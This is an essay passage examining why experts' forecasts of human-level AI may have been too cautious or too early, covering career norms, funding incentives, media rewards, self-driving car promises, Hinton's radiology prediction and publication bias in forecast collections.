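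In a comment on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, one reader objected that the idea of a "first trial" makes no sense for AGI and that the whole method is useless. Davidson had argued in his report that the results depend on the numbers a forecaster puts in, not on whether research is a series of trials. If so, the method can only show what a forecaster's assumptions imply, not whether to be cautious.

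### Were the old failures evidence about deep learning?

The early researchers had almost no computing power. In 1961, Marvin Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser points out that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is about 2.9 million times faster than an IBM 704. Davidson estimates that the price of computation fell by a factor of a hundred billion between 1956 and 2020.

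If human-level AI requires about as much computation as a brain performs, nobody could have built it before about 2000. In that case, 44 of the 60 years of failure were not a real test, and a forecaster shouldn't count them.

LeCun's list of five failed methods has a similar problem, because two of them, perceptrons and neural nets, are ancestors of deep learning. Mitchell explains that deep networks had existed since the 1970s but began to work on a large scale only when researchers had huge datasets, fast parallel chips and better training methods. So at least one method on the list got past its earlier limits when the hardware improved.

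LeCun could fairly have answered in 2014 that nobody knew how far more computing power would take the method, and that enthusiasts for every earlier method had also had reasons to think theirs was different. That answer was weaker by 2022, when deep learning had been improving quickly for ten years. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* summarizes the rule as saying that whatever has gone on for some number of years will probably go on for about as many again, so the rule would have predicted about eleven more years of quick improvement. A forecaster who applies it to AI's failures but not to deep learning's successes is using evidence selectively. That makes the 2022 respondents' errors about language harder to excuse than LeCun's doubts in 2014.

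*An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs* (2023), a post on the blog Measure is unceasing, uses only the ages of 206 unsolved mathematical conjectures to predict how many will be solved. Its 90% ranges are 6 to 16 within three years and 23 to 40 within ten. If AI solves many more than that, the rule will have failed because it doesn't account for new tools.

Arguments against the old methods also persisted after the methods changed. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, Stuart's brother, published a critique of AI that Muehlhauser considers largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the techniques of the time. A reader who forgot that condition would have applied his conclusion to neural networks too.

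### A few memorable failures

There were also fewer failed forecasts than the field's reputation suggested. Of the 95 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala examined, only 15 had failed by 2012, because most of the others hadn't come due. One of the 95 came from Brad Darrach, the journalist who quoted Minsky in Life. The median respondent in the 1972 poll expected to wait 50 years, which had not yet passed in 2016. People who said that AI experts had always been too optimistic were mostly thinking of a few founders.

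People could have learned boldness, caution or distrust of caution from Claude Shannon, depending on which of his forecasts they remembered. In 1961 he said he confidently expected a laboratory to produce something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years, a failed prediction that Mitchell quotes. In a more sceptical 1963 article, quoted by Muehlhauser, he also warned that predictions about technology are more often than not "far too conservative", because people extend a straight line when progress is exponential.

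### How a norm becomes a belief

When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she received advice not to use the term "artificial intelligence" on her job applications. The advice was about getting hired, so anyone could follow it and still believe that human-level AI was twenty years away.

But students can't see what their teachers privately believe. Suppose the researcher whose median is 20 years says 34, because colleagues punish early dates three times as heavily as late ones, and her students adopt 34 as their own median. If the penalty has disappeared by the time they publish, they will say 34 because they believe it. If the penalty remains and they are as unsure as she was, they will say 59, and a third generation that believes them will say 101. Each generation facing the penalty exaggerates by about the same factor, but from the second generation on, even the private beliefs are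 too late.

Real students also read papers and train models, which should move their views back toward the evidence. This effect may be weak for a question like when human-level AI will arrive, since there is little evidence about it and most researchers don't need to form a view.

The original reason for the caution also tends to get lost. A supervisor who crosses out an early date may say that reviewers will laugh at it, or just that it isn't serious. A student who is told it isn't serious learns that the date is wrong, not that it is risky to state. Years later, asked why they expect AGI to take so long, the student may give LeCun's argument about the highway and the wall. It is a good argument, and they may find it entirely convincing, but they already held the conclusion when they first heard it.

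It is hard to tell from a survey whether researchers absorbed caution as a norm or became cautious by studying the record, since both groups are sincere and may cite the same past failures. New results should change the minds of those who reasoned from evidence, while new opinions among respected colleagues should sway those who absorbed the norm. Researchers encountered both within months, first with ChatGPT and then with the new opinions of Hinton and Bengio.

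## Were there also rewards for bold predictions?

After Hubert Dreyfus published his critique of AI in 1965, Herbert Simon called it "garbage". Dreyfus taught at MIT, and he remembered that colleagues working on AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, disagreed with Dreyfus but made a point of eating with him because he thought the others were being childish.

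In that case, a pessimist lost standing. Fear of hype would have made forecasts too cautious only if the penalty fell mostly on optimists, and even after the winters many people had good reasons to exaggerate.

### Money for early dates

Rodney Brooks (2025) complains that hype steers venture capital toward anything that promises an impossibly large payoff. He writes that investors seem to prefer an untested idea that could change the world to a tested one that could become a steady business.

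That preference can be rational. Suppose an investor can put $1 million into either of two companies. The first has a 60% chance of returning $3 million, which is worth $1.8 million on average. The second has a 5% chance of returning $100 million, which is worth $5 million on average. If the second founder admitted that the chance was 1%, the average would fall to $1 million and the investor would choose the first company. The second company will probably fail either way, and the investor won't be able to tell from its failure whether the chance was 5% or 1%.

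People who award grants can respond in the same way. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that a simulation of the human brain would be ready by 2019. The European Union later promised more than a billion euros to the Human Brain Project, which he had founded. The simulation was not ready by the end of 2019.

Researchers can also attract money by exaggerating a rival's progress. When Japan's Fifth Generation project wound down in 1992, the New York Times reported that some American computer scientists privately thought their colleagues had overstated the Japanese threat to get more research money from Washington. The project's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said that critics had first called him reckless for setting ambitious goals and now blamed him for missing them.

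An online essay in 2019 argued that something similar was happening with AGI, and that people were predicting early dates because such predictions bring in money and the public was falling for them. The essayist had discussed an organisation that expected AGI within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, saying that publishing them would help others build AGI even sooner. A colleague admired this as a lie that nobody could disprove.

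Readers raised good objections. One was that anybody could write an equally convincing essay about a bias toward late dates. Another reader described such a bias, saying that most researchers expected AGI to take a long time, associated early dates with hype, and worried that the field would lose its credibility and funding if a bubble burst. A third pointed out that many people who expected AGI soon worked for non-profits, so business incentives couldn't explain their views. Someone replied that non-profits and universities also gain from new dangers, because people then come to them for advice.

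One reader suggested that the safest thing for an AI researcher to say was that AGI is very far away but narrow AI will have profound practical uses. This makes the work sound important enough to fund without making the researcher sound wild. The Stanford panel of 2016 said roughly this, though its members may have believed it.

The essay explained why people might exaggerate, but didn't show that they had. About six years later, a participant in the original discussion who had worried about hype wrote that they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects, and that the boosters had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives.

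### The press and the confident expert

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting about 82,000 predictions from 284 experts, mostly about politics and economics. On average the experts did only slightly better than random guessing, according to a summary from Marquette University Law School. Doctorates, years of experience and access to secret information made almost no difference to their accuracy, but the more famous experts were less accurate.

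Newspapers and broadcasters may keep using experts who are repeatedly wrong. In *The problem with punditry*, published in The Jerusalem Post, Tetlock wrote that his results were closer to the sceptics' view, in which the media choose voices that appeal to popular prejudices. He told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that diffidence is the wrong strategy for an expert who wants attention.

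Tetlock calls experts who explain everything with one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who draw on many smaller ideas "foxes". Foxes are more accurate on average, but in WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* he said that hedgehogs had made a disproportionate share of the most far-sighted predictions of the previous 50 years. Anyone who looks for people who foresaw a surprising event will therefore find many hedgehogs, and may trust the hedgehogs' next forecasts too much.

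Tetlock's finding supports only part of the case that the press rewarded AI hype. His experts weren't forecasting AI, and a confident expert can be a pessimist. "AGI is a fantasy" is as quotable as "AGI by 2030", and both are more useful to an editor than a forecast that AGI will probably come between 2030 and 2100.

Companies have a more direct reason to prefer early dates, since they can use them as advertising. In February 2011, IBM's program Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show Jeopardy. Brooks quotes a newspaper report from that week in which IBM executives described a voice-operated assistant for doctors that might be available in as little as 18 months. Doctors and health executives Brooks had never met asked him about the future of medicine, and he told them it would stay much the same.

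### Promises about self-driving cars

Car and taxi companies made some of the boldest predictions of the 2010s. Gizmodo Australia's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?* and Automotive World's *Autonomous vehicle reality check* describe several, and the blog Pushing Pixels presents Lyft's promise alongside its later announcement that it was selling its self-driving business.

| Company | Promise | What happened |
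|---|---|---|
| Lyft | In 2016, that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years | Agreed in April 2021 to sell its self-driving division to a Toyota subsidiary |
| Ford | Thousands of fully autonomous vehicles by 2021 | Missed the date |
| Nissan | Full autonomy on the road by 2020 | Missed the date |
| General Motors | Self-driving cars in 2019 | Missed the date, later ran a taxi service called Cruise, and closed it in December 2024 |
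| Tesla | Full self-driving "next year" | Made the same promise 11 years in a row, by Brooks's count in January 2025 |

Missing a predicted date doesn't seem to have done the most harm to self-driving car companies. Lyft gave up its self-driving division, as Uber had done four months earlier when it was trying to become profitable. General Motors suspended Cruise in late 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) adds that Cruise had not been entirely open about its safety problems. Elon Musk continued to run Tesla and renew his promise of self-driving cars. It is harder to trace what, if anything, the executives at Ford and Nissan lost.

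Under Brooks's strict test, a car that gets remote help from a person isn't self-driving. By a looser test, the companies' predictions were several years too early. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, ran taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in five major American cities in 2025, and planned to reach ten in 2026. The cars still sometimes need help. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, they sent requests for human confirmation faster than staff could answer them, and lines of waiting taxis blocked the junctions.

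Brooks published his own dated predictions on 1 January 2018. He believes many readers found them very pessimistic at the time, but he now thinks he was slightly too optimistic overall. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he remembers people taking "great offense" at his forecast that electric cars wouldn't make up 30% of American car sales before 2027. In 2025 they made up less than 8.5%. So caution could annoy people too, at least when they were enthusiastic about the technology.

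Brooks grades himself, though, and many of his predictions say only that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a forecast is wrong if the technology arrives early, but no delay can make it wrong. He acknowledges this about his dates for people on Mars, which he now considers wildly optimistic but still expects to mark as "not wrong".

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a machine learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, Fortune). The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience and found the argument compelling. But when he and his co-authors later examined it for a book, they listed five roles people would keep in medical imaging, such as choosing the image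 and overruling the machine.

Hinton was partly right. A program called CheXNet, released in 2017, could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. But demand for radiologists reached a record high. The Mayo Clinic employed 55% more of them in 2025 than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Their average salary in 2025 was $571,000.

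AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports Hinton's explanation to the New York Times in May 2025. He said he had spoken too broadly, had been thinking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He had won a Nobel Prize by then, so the mistake had evidently not ruined his career.

Some people who believed his bad forecast were worse off for it. A radiologist writing in The New Republic eight years after the speech knew at least a few people who had given up this well-paid profession for other careers because of such predictions. By then there was a record shortage of radiologists, and some centres had months-long imaging backlogs, though a few lost recruits don't explain a national shortage.

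When Hinton predicted the end of radiology to an audience of investors and entrepreneurs, he still thought Shane Legg's early date for human-level AI was crazy. His example suggests that the fear of hype, if it affected him at all, depended on the subject.

### Sceptics who never publish a date

If people who expect AGI soon are more likely to publish a date than people who don't, collected forecasts will be earlier than general opinion. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons to expect this. People tend to write about opinions that others don't already hold. They also worry more about something they expect in ten years than about something they expect in a hundred, and publishers may prefer the more alarming book.

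Sceptics' forecasts can also go unrecorded without anyone meaning to exclude them. Suppose ten people write books about life in 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Only those who expect it before 2050 need to mention it, so someone who collects forecasts from the books will find only early dates.

Collectors have also introduced this bias by mistake. Ray Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. One collection counted the bet as a forecast by Kurzweil but recorded nothing for Kapor. The same collection included several forecasts of exactly 70 years from a group who apparently had to choose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". The collectors turned the first answer into a date and ignored the other two.

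Some pessimists may never answer the question, because they think the technology is impossible or irrelevant. Others may feel too unsure to name a year. Their silence can shift the median forecast as much as silence among optimists. In the earlier example, five researchers expected a capability in 2030, 2035, 2045, 2060 and 2080, and the median moved from 2045 to 2060 when the two boldest kept quiet. If the two most sceptical keep quiet instead, the median moves to 2035.

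Surveys should suffer less from this problem, because answering takes little effort and people usually decide to take part before they see the questions. AI Impacts found that median dates were earlier in public statements than in surveys, by less than a decade. This counts against the idea of selective silence. If researchers had kept early dates out of their public statements but given them in anonymous surveys, the survey dates should have been earlier.

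The comparison is weak evidence, however. AI Impacts calls it rough and says it controlled for almost nothing. The people who make public statements also differ from the people who fill in surveys. In the collection AI Impacts used, only 16 of the 41 statements made since 2000 came from AI researchers outside the small field of AGI. Other AI researchers could have kept quiet while AGI researchers and futurists predicted most of the early dates.

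Career choice adds another bias, because people who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, and especially into AGI. In AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, the median AGI researcher gave a date about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. AI Impacts concluded that experts in both groups were probably too optimistic by decades, but acknowledged that the AGI researchers might have known more. This now seems more likely, because AI has reached some mathematical milestones decades before the typical survey respondent expected.

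### After ChatGPT

In a talk at MIT in late 2023, Brooks said that "Fear Of Being A Wimpy Techno-Pessimist And Looking Stupid Later" was driving people toward hype. According to Brooks, this fear and the fear of missing out lead people to copy each other and to invest money, effort or hope in marginal ideas once they become popular. He also said that young researchers follow fashionable topics because they don't want to seem old-fashioned.

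This would reverse the reputational asymmetry, so that forecasters would be penalized more for predicting too little progress, or predicting it too late, than for predicting too much too soon. Brooks presents this as his own impression and offers no data on how many people feel this way. It would also be hard to tell from outside whether someone had sincerely become more optimistic after using ChatGPT or was afraid of seeming timid.

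A survey for the AAAI, which had also set up the sceptical panel of 2008, provides some numbers. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) describes the project, in which a panel of 24 experienced researchers worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and collected the views of 475 others. Brooks chaired the chapter on hype. About 170 of the 475 answered its questions, and Brooks, in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, gives the results:

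- 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matched reality.
- 90% said that the mismatch was hindering research, including 74% who said that hype was driving the direction of research.
- 78% wanted the research community to organise fact-checking of claims about AI.

Brooks warns that these respondents chose to answer the questions on hype, so people annoyed by it may be over-represented. The wording was also a problem, because someone who thought the public underestimated AI would also have disagreed that perception matched reality. The second question asked how the mismatch was hindering research, which assumed that it was. Still, the answers suggest that many researchers disapproved of hype but saw it influencing what their colleagues worked on.

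Of the 475 people in the full survey, 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A young academic who predicted the opposite would therefore have disagreed with most of the senior people around them, though that doesn't mean they would have been ridiculed. The same prediction would have been close to the official position at a company built on scaling.

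Sceptics could still make bold predictions without obvious harm. In January 2024, Brooks warned that "yet another AI winter" might be just around the corner (Los Angeles Times, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, 2024). No such winter has come, and the leading AI companies' revenue has kept growing quickly. The warning didn't keep Brooks from chairing the AAAI chapter, though when he took that role it was too early to say he had been wrong.

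By 2026 the most prominent accusations of hype were aimed at company leaders. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, LeCun advised, "Don't listen to CEOs", because they gain from making their own products seem powerful. He called the idea that AI would eliminate 20% of jobs "ridiculously stupid". *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* (Angelo, 2026) reported his criticism alongside two forecasts from such leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to wipe out half of entry-level white-collar work, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft thought this would happen within 18 months, a deadline that hasn't passed yet.

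LeCun is right about the motive, but he has one too, because he runs a rival kind of AI company. He also told Axios that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning", which is hard to reconcile with the open mathematical problems AI solved that year. Although company leaders have an interest in predicting early dates, their forecasts of AI progress were the closest to what happened among the groups Benjamin Todd compared.

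Gary Marcus believes that accusations of hype have had too little effect. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that claims of imminent AGI made AI companies more powerful and drowned out calmer predictions. He adds, without giving a forecast, that "even if we have 10-20 years, it's not a lot". In 2016 the White House had called human-level AI within 20 years "very unlikely". A decade later, one of the field's best-known sceptics could mention that timescale without sounding like an enthusiast.

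Being accused of hype probably still does people some harm in universities, where most of the AAAI survey respondents who made the accusation work. It seems to do company leaders very little harm, since their investors and customers don't depend on the approval of academics.

### Different listeners, different errors

Under the quantile rule, a researcher with one private belief can give very different forecasts to different audiences. If her median is 20 years, with a sigma of 0.8, she will say about 34 years to colleagues who punish early dates three times as heavily as late ones. If she talks to investors who fear missing a boom and punish late dates three times as heavily as early ones, she will say about 12 years, the point by which she sees a 25% chance of success.

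A single asymmetry between the penalties for bold and cautious predictions is therefore too simple to describe the whole field. Academics mocked OpenAI for exaggerating the importance of GPT-2, but an earlier generation avoided Dreyfus because he was dismissive of AI. Investors can lose only what they put in, so they can afford to back many founders who predict progress too early. Journalists want confident predictions and seldom check later whether they came true on time.

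Funders vary the most in how they respond to bold predictions. The European Union rewarded Markram's ambition, while Open Philanthropy worried about how a grant to MIRI would look. A researcher applying to a cautious committee might do best to promise useful narrow tools and not mention AGI, even if AGI was the reason for the work.

Members of the public have little reason to want forecasts that are too early or too late, but they rarely see a forecaster's record when they decide whom to believe. A medical student who avoided radiology in 2016 because of a prediction that AI would soon replace radiologists could have missed a good career. A writer who trusted the researchers surveyed in the summer of 2022 would have expected several years to prepare for programs like ChatGPT, but had about three months.
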